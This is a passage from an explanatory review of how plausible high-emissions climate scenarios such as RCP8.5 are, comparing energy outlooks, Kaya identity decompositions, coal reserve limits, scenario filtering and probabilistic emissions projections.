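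Some researchers suspect the IEA of a similar bias. Teske's *IEA World Energy Outlook critical review 2000-2020* found that the agency had overestimated the role of fossil fuels, nuclear power and carbon capture. In *The gravity of status quo*, Mohn argues that the IEA's outlooks favour fossil fuels. Mohn says this bias could be accidental, since forecasters are cautious and power plants last for decades, but adds that it would also suit the IEA's member nations and the oil industry, to which the agency has connections.

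The errors alone don't show which of these explanations is right. The EIA also underestimated wind and solar and overestimated US coal, and by law no other government official has to approve its forecasts. Caution and the assumption that policies won't change are enough to produce that pattern. BP repeatedly cut its gas projections, which fits the charge of self-interest better because BP sells gas. But BP's 2020 outlook went against that interest. The World Economic Forum's *World has already passed ‘peak oil’, BP figures reveal* (2020) described it as a dramatic break with BP's earlier projections of steadily rising energy demand. BP has since moved its projected peak in oil demand to 2030.

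Critics have also made the opposite charge, that the IEA has become too optimistic about the move away from fossil fuels. A document from the US Senate Energy Committee said that no other credible business-as-usual projection had oil and gas demand peaking before 2030, as the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario did. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Energy Delusions* called the IEA outlook's view of the future "at best, distorted and, at worst, dangerously wrong".

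It is too early to test the projected oil and gas peaks. The IEA's 2024 outlook also projected that CO2 emissions would reach a turning point in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*. Emissions rose that year, and the small fall projected for 2026 is due in large part to the oil shock, so it is too early to judge that claim as well. Coal is the critics' best evidence so far, because it reached a record soon after the IEA had cut its projections. But the IEA also underestimated solar for most of three decades, which is evidence against the critics.

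Even in the Current Policies Scenario, which critics of the IEA's optimism prefer, emissions in 2050 are 34 billion tonnes lower than in RCP8.5, so the comparison with RCP8.5 doesn't require settling the dispute.

### How much weight an outlook can bear

The table sets past errors in world projections beside the amount by which RCP8.5 exceeds the IEA's Current Policies Scenario.

| Years ahead | Past error | Excess in RCP8.5 |
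|---|---|---|
| About 5 (2030) | usually within 5% | 28% |
| About 15 (2040) | 2–11% | 55% |
| About 25 (2050) | perhaps 10–30% | 85% |

The first row uses the EIA's projections of energy use in 2000, and the second uses the worked example. Five years ahead, an outlook is strong evidence that emissions will be below RCP8.5. A shock as large as the pandemic would change the result by about 5%, far less than the gap between the outlook and RCP8.5. Fifteen years ahead, the evidence is still good, though it comes from fewer editions of the outlook.

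The third row is provisional, because the EIA projections in the example have not reached their final years. The IEA's current scenarios give an estimate of their likely error. With process emissions added, the EIA's 2011 figure for 2035 is 45.2 billion tonnes, which is 13% above the Current Policies Scenario and about 27% above the Stated Policies Scenario. RCP8.5 is roughly 40 to 60% above these two scenarios in the same year.

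A future error could also be larger than any in this small sample. China's emissions in 2010 were about 63% higher than the IEA's average projection. An error that large for the whole world would raise 2050 emissions in the Current Policies Scenario from 40 to 65 billion tonnes, which is still below the 74 billion in RCP8.5.

A 25-year outlook can support the claim that emissions will probably be far below RCP8.5, but not a precise estimate of how far. The Current Policies and Stated Policies scenarios differ by about 8 billion tonnes in 2050, which is within the range of past forecasting errors, so we can't tell which is right.

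## Finding the causes of the gap

Emissions can fall short of a scenario because the economy grew less than modellers assumed, because each dollar of output took less energy, or because the energy was cleaner. Researchers separate these explanations with the Kaya identity, which writes CO2 emissions as the product of four factors:

CO2 = population × (GDP / population) × (energy / GDP) × (CO2 / energy)

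The third factor is energy intensity and the fourth is carbon intensity. Population, GDP and energy cancel out on the right-hand side, so the identity is true by definition for any country, year or scenario.

### How the growth rates add up

Because logarithms turn the product into a sum, the logarithmic growth rates of the four factors add up exactly to that of emissions. The table uses invented numbers, in percent a year.

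| | Scenario | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| GDP per person | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Energy intensity | −1.4 | −1.4 | 0.0 |
| Carbon intensity | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| CO2 emissions | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

After 15 years, emissions in this scenario are 16% above the observed level, and GDP per person accounts for four-fifths of the gap. Percentage changes in factors add up only approximately to the percentage change in their product. For example, if one factor rises by 10% and another falls by 10%, their product falls by 1%, since 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

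The identity shows which factor differs, but not why. A carbon tax, cheap solar panels and a glut of natural gas can all lower carbon intensity. The factors also affect each other, because GDP is the numerator of GDP per capita and the denominator of energy intensity. If GDP is lower than projected and energy use isn't proportionally lower, energy intensity is higher than projected, which offsets part of the GDP error.

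### Slower economic growth up to 2017

Burgess and colleagues applied the identity to the baselines in the Fifth Assessment and SSP databases. For each factor, they calculated a growth error, *E*, the projected growth rate minus the observed one. The observed rates come from IEA data for 2005–2017, while the projected rates cover 2005–2020, so the comparison assumes growth in the scenarios was fairly steady over those 15 years.

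Emissions grew more slowly than in most baselines mainly because GDP per person did too. All of the SSP baselines overestimated its growth in every region, and most of the Fifth Assessment baselines overestimated it in every region except Asia. Population projections were accurate. Projected carbon intensity was slightly too high in most places, which added a little to the gap.

Projected energy intensity was about right globally, but only because regional errors cancelled out. Most baselines had it too high in the rich countries of the OECD and too low in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. One possible reason is that energy-intensive industries moved from richer to poorer countries. Another is the GDP effect described above, since these poorer regions also had large GDP errors.

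The period is short and includes the 2008–2009 recession, so Burgess and colleagues repeated the calculation without those two years. Leaving them out nearly eliminated the GDP error in the OECD and reduced it substantially in the former Soviet Union, but made little difference elsewhere. In developing regions, GDP per person grew about 1 to 3 percentage points a year more slowly than projected. Burgess and colleagues point to events such as the Arab Spring, the Syrian civil war and Venezuela's inflation crisis.

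Removing a recession also favors the scenarios, because there will be more recessions before 2100. Recessions tend to be larger than booms, so a projection of smooth growth will usually be too high on average. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose forecasts many modellers use, has tended to overestimate growth partly for this reason.

### Lower carbon intensity up to 2040

The 2019 outlooks from BP, the EIA, ExxonMobil and the IEA all put energy-related emissions in 2040 below the lowest baseline in either database. To find out why, Burgess and colleagues compared each factor's growth from 2020 to 2040 in the baselines with its growth in the IEA's scenarios. The table shows how the SSP baselines differed from the Current Policies Scenario.

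| Baseline | GDP per person | Energy per person | Carbon intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | much faster growth | similar | higher growth |
| SSP2 | slightly slower | faster | higher growth |
| SSP3 | much slower | similar | higher growth |
| SSP4 | slightly slower | faster | higher growth |
| SSP5 | much faster | faster | higher growth |

Carbon intensity is the only factor that differs in the same direction in every row. In most baselines it does not decline without climate policy, while in the IEA's scenarios it falls as coal's share of energy shrinks. Coal also affects energy intensity, because coal plants waste more of their fuel's energy than most alternatives.

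GDP explains little of this projected gap, but the scenarios' growth projections could still be wrong. The IEA takes its GDP projections from the IMF, and the SSP modellers used IMF projections for the years before 2018. Burgess (2021) points out in a summary of the study that the two sets may therefore share the same errors. If the IMF was too optimistic, emissions could fall below the IEA's scenarios as well.

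### Can GDP catch up?

A country that falls behind a projection could still reach the projected income later by growing faster. Burgess and colleagues calculated how much faster. They assumed that the growth error *E* lasted for the 15 years from 2005 to 2020 and spread the missing growth over the years that remained:

Catch-up rate to 2040 = projected growth rate for 2020–2040 + (15/20) × E

Catch-up rate to 2100 = projected growth rate for 2020–2100 + (15/80) × E

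Suppose a scenario has GDP per person growing by 2% a year throughout, but actual growth is zero until 2020. By then, income is 26% below the scenario. Catching up by 2040 would require growth of 3.5% a year, while catching up by 2100 would require only 2.4%. If growth returned to 2%, income would stay 26% below the scenario.

The paper also includes versions with the IMF's April 2020 forecast of the pandemic recession, and versions that double the pandemic's effect. It compares the results with a survey of macroeconomists by Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus. In the OECD and Asia, the rates needed by 2040 were higher on average than the experts' projections, but the ranges largely overlapped. In Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, and the former Soviet Union, the required rates were at or above the extreme high end of the experts' range.

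Burgess and colleagues concluded that GDP per person is unlikely to catch up with the baselines by 2040 but could do so by 2100. There is more time to recover from a past shortfall by 2100, and economists disagree widely about growth over a century. Statistical projections of world growth in GDP per person range from about 1% to 3% a year.

If the growth error had continued until 2025, the same method would give a higher required growth rate. The shortfall from 20 years would have to be made up in the 15 years to 2040, so the scenario in the example would require growth of 4.7% a year.

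Ageing populations and debt are also among the reasons to expect slower growth than in the baselines. The baselines leave out economic damage from climate change, which is hard to justify at high emissions. In SSP5-8.5, today's developing regions become much richer by 2100 than rich countries are now, even though some researchers expect the scenario's warming to make parts of those regions uninhabitable. Some economists estimate far smaller losses, such as 8.5% of GDP at 6°C of warming, so the size of the damage is very uncertain.

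### RCP8.5 doesn't depend on fast growth

Burgess and colleagues' result describes whole sets of baselines, and it doesn't apply equally to RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5. In RCP8.5, income per person grows 1.1% a year, from roughly $7,000 in 2005 to only about $20,000 in 2100. In SSP5-8.5, it grows close to 3% a year, from roughly $10,000 in 2010 to about $135,000 at purchasing power parity in 2100.

RCP8.5 is therefore near the bottom of the 1–3% range and SSP5-8.5 near the top. Slow economic growth over the century would be a strong reason to doubt SSP5-8.5, but the world could still become as rich as RCP8.5 assumes. RCP8.5's high emissions come from a large population, slow improvements in efficiency and, above all, coal.

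Population explains only about a tenth of the gap between RCP8.5 and the Current Policies Scenario in 2050, measured on a logarithmic scale. RCP8.5 has more than 10 billion people by then, compared with 9.57 billion in the IEA's scenarios. Population could matter more later in the century. Some demographers expect 6 to 9 billion people in 2100, and having 9 billion instead of the 12 billion in RCP8.5 would cut emissions by a quarter if nothing else changed.

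### Why models return to coal

Coal use in RCP8.5 rises almost tenfold between 2000 and 2100. *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question* (Ritchie and Dowlatabadi, 2016) calculates that coal accounts for 3,800 of the scenario's 7,200 billion tonnes of fossil CO2 this century. Coal emissions average 72 billion tonnes a year in the 2090s, or about 6 tonnes per person, compared with about 16 billion tonnes a year today, or about 2 per person.

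Sustained growth in coal use per person would break with history. In a 2017 paper, Ritchie and Dowlatabadi found that world coal use had averaged 18 gigajoules (GJ) per person a year since 1965 and had been fairly steady since the 1920s, though China's boom raised it to 21 GJ. Yet coal use per person grows for an extended period in 98% of the Fifth Assessment baselines, and by as much as 640% by 2100.

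Ritchie and Dowlatabadi trace this "return to coal" to how models represent fuel supply. Reserves are deposits that companies could extract with current technology at current prices, while resources include everything thought to be in the ground. In 1997 the energy researcher Hans-Holger Rogner proposed that extraction becomes cheaper with experience, by about 1% a year. At that rate, fuel that costs $40 a barrel to extract would cost $24 after 50 years, so resources would gradually become reserves.

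Many models adopted some form of this idea. Rogner's original supply curve applied all the future savings at once, which made fuel look cheap decades before anyone had the technology to extract it at that price. Some later models add the savings gradually. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi found that the theory explained trends in the operating costs of oil and gas production but not what had happened to coal.

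The second problem is that companies look for only a few decades' worth of oil and gas, because they gain little from finding more. Reserves of these fuels usually equal 30 to 50 years of production. Coal lies in broad seams that geologists can map easily, and estimates of its reserves have ranged from 100 to 900 years of production. In a model that extends to 2100, known oil therefore runs short around mid-century, but there is still plenty of coal, which can be turned into liquid fuel.

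To test this explanation, Ritchie and Dowlatabadi checked when coal starts to replace oil in the baselines. The shift began around 2030 in the median and around 2050 at the 20th and 80th percentiles, roughly where knowledge of oil reserves runs out. They acknowledge that rising oil costs could produce the same pattern, so the test supports their explanation without confirming it.

Earlier projections were wrong in a similar way. In the 1970s, researchers used a forerunner of MESSAGE, the model behind RCP8.5, to project a surge in liquid fuel made from coal. In their high scenario, production reached 30 million barrels a day by 2030. In 2017, coal supplied far less than 1% of the world's liquid fuel. One American study from the same period overestimated US coal use per person by a factor of five, even in a scenario designed to emphasise solar power.

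### How much coal can people recover?

RCP8.5 uses around 40,000 exajoules (EJ) of coal this century. The German geological agency's 2015 estimate of hard coal reserves was 15,300 EJ, according to Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's 2016 paper. All 223 baseline runs that they examined use more coal than that by 2100, and 60% use more than twice as much.

Reserve estimates have also fallen, whereas the learning theory predicts that they should rise. Coal prices and production both doubled after 2000, which should have encouraged companies to find more coal worth mining, but reserves fell by roughly 15%. Compared with assessments from around 1990, the energy in the world's hard coal reserves fell by two-thirds.

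Part of this decline came from correcting the 1989 figure, which was very high because it counted Chinese coal in the ground as recoverable. Mining accounts for up to 80% of the decline since 2001. Technology also reduced reserves, because large modern machines work only in seams with simple geology. Mechanisation helped cut Germany's assessed reserves by 90%.

The limit on coal reserves matters mainly after 2050. At 160 EJ a year, close to the rate of use in 2014, reserves of 15,300 EJ would last about 95 years. Even in Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's illustration of RCP8.5 with limited coal, coal use grows as in the original scenario until about 2040. A shortage of coal therefore can't explain why emissions are below RCP8.5 today.

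### Solar costs and coal demand

Cheaper alternatives are a better explanation for the near term. RCP8.5's designers assumed that the cost of renewable technologies would fall by less than 10% each time installed capacity doubled. After six doublings, the cost would still be more than half its original level. If it fell by 20% per doubling instead, a rate chosen for comparison, it would be about a quarter of its original level.

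Burgess and colleagues compared the capital cost of solar power relative to coal in RCP8.5 and in the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario, and found that high-emissions baselines had substantially overestimated the relative cost of solar. Investment costs for coal also keep falling in RCP8.5, so other energy sources have little cost advantage in the model.

Cheap solar has not yet caused a clear fall in world coal use. In 2017, Ritchie and Dowlatabadi thought coal use per person was unlikely to grow further because China's expansion seemed to have ended. But world coal use has since reached new records, and Ritchie and Rosado's *Global CO2 emissions from fossil fuels are set to fall in 2026* reports another slight increase this year.

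Coal use per person, however, has hardly changed. The coal figures in Raimi and colleagues' comparison of energy outlooks imply about 22 GJ per person in 2024, close to the 21 GJ that Ritchie and Dowlatabadi reported. In the IEA's Current Policies Scenario, coal use per person falls to about 14 GJ by 2050. The world is not on a path to three times today's coal emissions per person.

### Replies to the coal argument

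**Coal reserves are uncertain.** Ritchie and Dowlatabadi cite recent estimates of recoverable coal between 8,000 and 25,500 EJ, well below RCP8.5's 40,000 EJ. But one analysis used 35,000 ± 45,000 EJ, based on estimates published since 1913, and gave RCP8.5 a 12% chance. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi object that more than 30% of those estimates exceed today's upper bound, and that the probability would be virtually zero without the outdated estimates.

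There is good reason to give less weight to old surveys that counted coal nobody could mine. "Virtually zero" is harder to defend, because coal estimates that fell by two-thirds in about two decades could change again.

**Technology could make more coal recoverable.** Burning coal underground and collecting the gas could expand reserves by up to 300%. Engineers first proposed this in 1868, but most trials have lasted only days or weeks, and several contaminated groundwater. The technique could still succeed, but a scenario that depends on it is a poor guide to what happens if current trends continue.

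A limit on coal is not enough to rule out very high emissions, because other fuels could replace the coal. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi estimated cumulative emissions if RCP8.5 kept the same energy demand but used only today's coal reserves. If natural gas replaced the missing coal, emissions would fall by just 15%, to 6,100 billion tonnes. They would fall to 4,950 billion tonnes with renewables, and to 4,600 billion with greater efficiency, about the same as in RCP6.0.

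However, RCP8.5 already includes large amounts of oil and gas from sources such as tar sands and shale, equivalent to 180 million barrels of oil a day throughout the century. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi doubt that production could go much higher. Energy would also cost more without cheap coal, which would reduce demand.

**The economy could grow faster.** Some of the macroeconomists in the survey expect enough growth to take GDP per person above every baseline by 2100. An extra percentage point of annual growth for 75 years would roughly double GDP, and emissions too if energy and carbon intensity followed the same path as before. Burgess and colleagues accept that such growth is possible but argue that the highest-emissions baselines would remain implausible because the carbon intensity in them would still be too high. The possibility of faster growth is a stronger objection to the claim that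 emissions must stay low than to their criticism of RCP8.5.

### The four factors since 2017

World GDP grew around 3.1% in 2025 while energy-related CO2 emissions rose 0.4%, according to IEA figures in GreenTech Lead's *Global CO2 Emissions Reach 38.4 bn Tonnes in 2025 as Growth Slows*. With population growth of about 0.9%, the identity gives the following breakdown.

| | Growth in 2025 (%) |
|---|---|
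| Population | 0.9 |
| GDP per person | 2.2 |
| Energy intensity and carbon intensity combined | −2.7 |
| CO2 emissions | 0.4 |

GDP and emissions data alone don't show how much of the 2.7% decline came from using less energy and how much from using cleaner energy. The size of the decline also depends on which emissions record is used. It is about 2.4% with the 0.7% rise in emissions that Deng and colleagues report, and about 1.9% with the 1.2% rise in *Global Carbon Budget 2026*.

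Cleaner electricity clearly accounts for part of the gap. Deng and colleagues found that power sector emissions fell by 0.9% in 2025 as clean sources expanded. They estimate that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of CO2. That is more than the whole gap with RCP8.5, but the two figures are not comparable because RCP8.5 also includes some nuclear, hydro and other clean power.

Emissions in RCP8.5 rise by 1.8% in 2025. For actual emissions to have grown that fast with the same 2.7% decline in CO2 per dollar of GDP, the world economy would have had to grow by about 4.5%. RCP8.5 assumes that GDP grows by less than 2% a year on average over the century, so a weak economy probably doesn't explain why the gap widened in 2025. The widening is consistent with Burgess and colleagues' expectation that energy would become cleaner than in the baselines.

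The explanation for 2005–2017 still stands, since later data can't change what caused the gap in those years. It is less clear which factor has mattered most since then. The pandemic added another recession, and one year of data can't show whether GDP per person has fallen further behind the baselines. Finding out would require repeating the growth-error calculation for each scenario with data up to 2025.

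Carbon intensity also appears to be falling in 2026. The Global Carbon Project projects lower fossil emissions while energy demand is still rising, though the oil shock accounts for some of the fall.

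## Filtering scenarios and estimating their probability

The four energy outlooks stop in 2050, so linking them to warming in 2100 requires further analysis. One option is to filter published scenarios for those that match recent emissions and near-term projections, then look up how much warming they lead to. The other is to build a model with uncertain inputs, run it thousands of times and count how often emissions exceed those in SSP5-8.5. Filtering is simpler but doesn't produce probabilities.

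### How the filter works

In their 2022 study, Pielke and colleagues filtered the Fifth Assessment and SSP databases, including scenarios with climate policy as well as baselines. They followed four steps:

1. Calculate a benchmark, the average yearly growth in fossil CO2 emissions from 2005 to 2050. It combines observations up to 2020 with the IEA's 2021 Stated Policies Scenario for later years.
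2. Calculate the growth of each scenario over the same period, leaving out scenarios that have no value for 2005 or 2050.
3. Keep the scenarios within 0.1 percentage points a year of the benchmark, then repeat with a tolerance of 0.3 points.
4. Look up the emissions and warming of the remaining scenarios in 2100.

They also ran the filter on 2005–2020 alone, without an energy outlook. The table shows how many scenarios passed, out of 1,059 from the Fifth Assessment database and 105 from the SSP database.

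| Period | Tolerance (points a year) | Fifth Assessment | SSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2020 | 0.1 | 64 | 7 |
| 2005–2020 | 0.3 | 243 | 23 |
| 2005–2050 | 0.1 | 26 | 9 |
| 2005–2050 | 0.3 | 85 | 19 |

Over 45 years, a difference in growth of 0.1 percentage points a year changes final emissions by about 5%, and a difference of 0.3 points changes them by about 14%. In the IEA's 2025 Stated Policies Scenario, fossil emissions grow by an average of 0.15% a year from 2005 to 2050. A scenario that starts from the same 2005 emissions passes the wider, 0.3-point filter if it emits between 28 and 36 billion tonnes in 2050. If the benchmark is the Current Policies Scenario, where emissions grow by 0.66% a year, the range is 35 to 46 billion tonnes. In RCP8.5, emissions grow by 2.1% a year and reach 74 billion tonnes, so it fails by a wide margin with either benchmark.

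Pielke and colleagues call the remaining scenarios "plausible", meaning that their emissions growth is consistent with observations and the IEA's projections. They do not assign probabilities to these scenarios.

### Warming in the remaining scenarios

All the scenarios that passed the 2005–2050 filter project warming of between 2°C and 3°C by 2100, with a median of 2.2°C. More than half resemble the SSP scenarios that reach a forcing of 3.4 W/m2. Their emissions peak before mid-century, and even the highest are slightly below 40 billion tonnes in 2100. None is in the range of the SSP scenarios that reach 6.0 W/m2, and SSP5-8.5 is much further away.

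The 3°C ceiling depends on the IEA's projection. When Pielke and colleagues used only the 2005–2020 record, a few scenarios with more than 3°C of warming also passed. When they replaced the Stated Policies Scenario with one in which governments achieve their announced targets, scenarios between 1.5°C and 2°C passed. *Most plausible 2005-2040 emissions scenarios project less than 2.5 degrees C* (Pielke and Burgess, 2021), an earlier version of the analysis, ended the comparison in 2040. It had the same median, but only 71% of the remaining scenarios were between 2°C and 3°C.

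These temperatures are central estimates for each scenario. The same emissions could cause more than 3°C of warming if the climate is more sensitive than the central estimate, or less than 2°C if it is less sensitive.

### The 2026 update

*Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C* (Pielke, 2026) repeated the exercise with observations up to 2025 and 1,318 scenarios from the database for the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report. The result depends on which energy outlook is used as the benchmark.

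| Benchmark | Median warming in 2100 |
|---|---|
| IEA 2021 outlook, with observations to 2020 | 2.4°C |
| IEA 2025, Stated Policies | 2.1°C |
| IEA 2025, Current Policies | 2.7°C |

The first row uses the assumptions of the 2022 study, which reported a median of 2.2°C. The gap between the two medians may be due to differences between the databases. A difference of 0.1 or 0.2°C between such medians is too small to show that the outlook for the climate has changed.

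The 0.6°C difference between the two 2025 benchmarks is more informative. Both medians support Pielke's conclusion that warming is likely to be between 2°C and 3°C, but one is close to the 2°C goal and the other is well above it. The IEA's two scenarios differ by about 120 billion tonnes of total CO2 emissions between 2025 and 2050, which is equivalent to only about 0.07°C at the conversion rate used earlier. Nearly all of the 0.6°C must therefore come from what the remaining scenarios assume about later decades or other gases. Scenarios with higher emissions in 2050 also tend to have weaker climate policy after 2050, so the choice of benchmark indirectly affects which later policies are assumed.

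The IEA's own warming estimates point to the same problem. They are 0.4°C higher than Pielke's median under Stated Policies and 0.2°C higher under Current Policies.

Other studies of current policies are closer to Pielke's higher figure. Hausfather reviewed five years of such studies in *An assessment of current policy scenarios over the 21st century* and found a median central estimate of 2.7°C. Most central estimates were between 2.3°C and 3°C. The typical range was 1.9°C to 3.7°C when uncertainty about emissions and the climate was included. Many climate scientists expect more warming than these central estimates. In a survey that Hausfather cites, 58% of IPCC authors saw at least an even chance of reaching 3°C by 2100.

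### Why the database is not a random sample

The median of a filtered set, like RCP8.5's percentile rank, depends on which scenarios modelling teams chose to submit. Teams often submitted scenarios to study a particular policy target.

Suppose 100 scenarios pass a filter. In 60, governments pursue a strict target and warming reaches 2.1°C, while in the other 40 the target is looser and warming reaches 2.7°C. The median is 2.1°C. If the teams had run the looser target twice as often, there would be 80 such scenarios and the median would be 2.7°C, although nothing about the real world would have changed.

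The actual results also consist mostly of policy scenarios. In all the baselines in the 2022 study, emissions grew faster to 2050 than in the benchmark, by more than 0.1 points a year, so the narrow filter kept none of them. The wide filter kept the only baseline within 0.3 points. In the other scenarios that passed, governments adopt climate policies, and emissions usually fall much faster after 2050 than they do today.

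The assumed decline is steep. In the median of the scenarios that passed, burning fossil fuels emits about 10 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2100, and technologies that capture CO2 or remove it from the air cancel out all of it. Pielke and colleagues did not assess whether removal on that scale is feasible, but they point out that it does not yet exist at scale. They add that warming above 3°C would become plausible again, by their definition, if emissions cuts fell behind the IEA's projection.

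A scenario can also pass because its errors cancel out. GDP per person grows too fast in most scenarios, including those that passed. In many that passed, energy use per dollar of GDP also falls too fast, which brings emissions back to the benchmark. Some of the scenarios that passed may have no warming figure, because the Fifth Assessment database lists temperatures for only 524 of its 1,184 scenarios.

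These problems affect the estimate of 2°C to 3°C much more than they affect the rejection of RCP8.5. Even with the Current Policies Scenario as the benchmark, growth in RCP8.5 to 2050 is 1.4 points a year above it, almost five times the wider tolerance. Submitting more or fewer scenarios to the database would not change this gap. However, the filter rejects the scenario's path to 2050 and does not calculate the chance of reaching similar forcing by another route.

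### Building a distribution from a model

To calculate such a chance, researchers need a model that can produce futures nobody has submitted to a database. Srikrishnan, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Highest CO2 Emissions Scenarios Are Extreme Given Observations and Expert Judgements*, built a small model of the world economy. Population and productivity determine GDP, and emissions follow from the technologies in use:

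CO2 = GDP × sum over technologies of (share of the economy × CO2 per dollar)

The model has four technologies. The first is pre-industrial and emits no fossil CO2, the second resembles coal, the third resembles oil and gas, and the fourth represents renewables and nuclear power. Each one replaces its predecessor gradually. The share of the economy that has moved to a given technology, or to a later one, by year *t* is

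1 / (1 + exp[−κ(t − τ)])

Here *τ* is the year when the share reaches half and *κ* is the speed of change. If *κ* is 0.05, for example, the share rises from 50% to 73% over the 20 years after *τ*.

Srikrishnan and colleagues started with a range of possible values for each input. For instance, they gave zero-carbon technology a 2.5% chance of reaching half the economy before 2050, with 2100 as the most likely date. They then used a Bayesian method to update these initial beliefs, giving more weight to combinations of inputs that reproduced past population, GDP and emissions, and to those that fit two surveys of experts. The weighted combinations give a distribution of future emissions, assuming no climate policy beyond what was already in place and no removal of CO2 from the air.

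In 90% of the model's futures, the world emits between 2,600 and 6,600 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2018 to 2100, with a median of about 4,400 billion. Emissions in SSP5-8.5 total about 7,700 billion tonnes over the same period, and the chance of exceeding that in the model is below 1%.

The median is still high, corresponding to roughly 3.6°C of warming under the paper's carbon budgets. The top of the 90% range reaches 78 to 85% of the SSP5-8.5 total, depending on the assumptions about fossil fuels and technology. Srikrishnan and colleagues conclude that SSP3-7.0 and a 6.0 W/m2 scenario are better baselines than SSP5-8.5, since both fall within the 90% range of their standard case for 2100.

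Changing the total amount of fossil fuel in the model made little difference. However, even the lowest of the three limits tested allows about 11,000 billion tonnes of CO2, much more than the 7,200 billion in RCP8.5. The result therefore does not test Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's argument that recoverable coal is far scarcer than high-emissions scenarios assume.

### Other sources of probability

Peiran Liu and Adrian Raftery relied more directly on past trends. Their method, which Raftery outlines in *Did the Paris Climate Agreement Work?*, applies the Kaya identity to each country, combining the last two factors into CO2 per dollar of GDP. A statistical model projects each country's factors, with a range of uncertainty, and multiplies them to get emissions.

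Using data up to 2015, Liu and Raftery projected 2.8°C of warming by 2100, with a likely range of 2.1°C to 3.9°C (Raftery, *Limiting warming to 2 C requires emissions reductions 80% above Paris Agreement*). Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2025) added data for 2015–2024 in *Mitigation efforts to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and meet the Paris Agreement*. CO2 per dollar fell by 3.1% a year in this period, compared with 1.1% before the Paris Agreement, but unexpectedly fast economic growth offset the gain (University of Washington, *The Paris Agreement is working but not well enough*, 2025). The new projection is 2.4°C, and the chance of staying below 2°C has risen from 5% to 17% (Altiorem, *Mitigation efforts to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and meet the Paris Agreement*).

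About a decade of new data therefore lowered the projection by 0.4°C. A method that extends past trends can respond quickly when a trend changes, but the projection will be wrong if the change does not last.

Experts can also supply the distribution. Resources for the Future produced 10,000 equally likely emissions scenarios, drawing on expert estimates of economic growth and emissions per dollar, to help calculate the damage from a tonne of CO2. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* explains that this calculation requires a best estimate of future emissions, so the scenarios include the climate policies that experts expect governments to adopt later.

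The Rhodium Climate Outlook 2026 also allows for new policy, but bases it on past policy adoption instead of expert opinion. Mobir and colleagues run an energy model with many combinations of the uncertain inputs. On average, greenhouse gas emissions fall from 52.8 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2024 to 47.4 billion in 2050, then hardly change. Power plants keep getting cleaner after 2060, but rising industrial emissions cancel out the improvement. In 2100, 90% of the results are between 31.4 and 65.6 billion tonnes.

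The average warming in the Rhodium projections is 2.9°C, with a 90% range of 2.1°C to 3.9°C. The average is 0.8°C higher than Pielke's median with the Stated Policies benchmark. Much of the difference probably comes from the second half of the century, when emissions stay roughly level in the Rhodium average but fall steeply in most of the filtered scenarios.

### Where the highest scenarios fall

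In *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) compared a survey of economists with statistical projections of growth in GDP per person to 2100. Both showed much more uncertainty than climate studies usually assume. Christensen et al. calculated a more than 35% chance that concentrations would exceed those in RCP8.5, which is very different from what the later studies found.

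Sarofim, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, combined the 10,000 expert-based scenarios with 1,001 versions of a simple climate model. This let them estimate the chance of exceeding a given level of forcing as well as a given level of emissions.

| Study | Level to exceed | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Christensen and colleagues | RCP8.5 concentrations | more than 35% |
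| Srikrishnan and colleagues | SSP5-8.5 cumulative CO2, 2018–2100 | below 1% |
| Liu and Raftery | SSP5-8.5 CO2 emissions in 2100 | below 5% |
| Mobir and colleagues | SSP5-8.5 greenhouse gas emissions in 2100 | below 5% |
| Sarofim and colleagues | SSP5-8.5 CO2 emissions in 2100 | 0.03% |
| Sarofim and colleagues | Forcing of 8.5 W/m2 in 2100 | 0.5% |

The two entries of "below 5%" are upper limits inferred from the 95th percentile of each distribution. A comparison in Sarofim and colleagues suggests that this percentile is about 73 billion tonnes of CO2 for Liu and Raftery, against 126 billion in SSP5-8.5. In the Rhodium projections, it is less than half the SSP5-8.5 level. The actual chances are therefore probably much lower than 5%.

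### Which assumptions drive the differences

The first two rows differ mainly because of economic growth. Srikrishnan and colleagues combined the survey by Christensen and colleagues with long historical records, in which growth was slower than the surveyed economists forecast. GDP per person grows by a median of about 1.2% a year in their model, and they consider the high end of the economists' forecasts unlikely. Uncertainty about productivity growth contributes to about three-quarters of the variation in cumulative emissions in the model, mostly by interacting with other inputs.

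Fast economic growth alone does not lead to SSP5-8.5, though. Income per person in that scenario grows by about 2.9% a year and CO2 emissions by 1.4%, while population is about the same in 2100 as in 2015. CO2 per dollar therefore falls by about 1.5% a year. If it fell by 3.1% a year instead, as it has since the Paris Agreement, emissions would decline slightly despite the same economic growth. The estimated chance of exceeding RCP8.5 because of fast growth therefore depends heavily on the assumed decline in CO2 per dollar, and most of the data showing a faster decline came after the 2018 paper.

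Liu and Raftery's median projection has faster growth in GDP per person than that of Srikrishnan and colleagues, at 1.8% a year compared with 1.2%. Its cumulative emissions are still about 30% lower, because CO2 emissions per dollar of GDP fall by 1.9% a year, compared with only 1.0% in the other model.

In the model by Srikrishnan and colleagues, once oil and gas have begun to replace coal, coal's share of the economy can only fall. SSP5-8.5 depends on coal regaining share, so the estimate of less than 1% excludes the way the scenario reaches high emissions. If there were a 5% chance that coal could regain share, and a 20% chance that emissions would then exceed SSP5-8.5, this would add one percentage point to the estimate. Nobody knows the right values, but these show that a small doubt about a model's structure can matter more than the probability it calculates.

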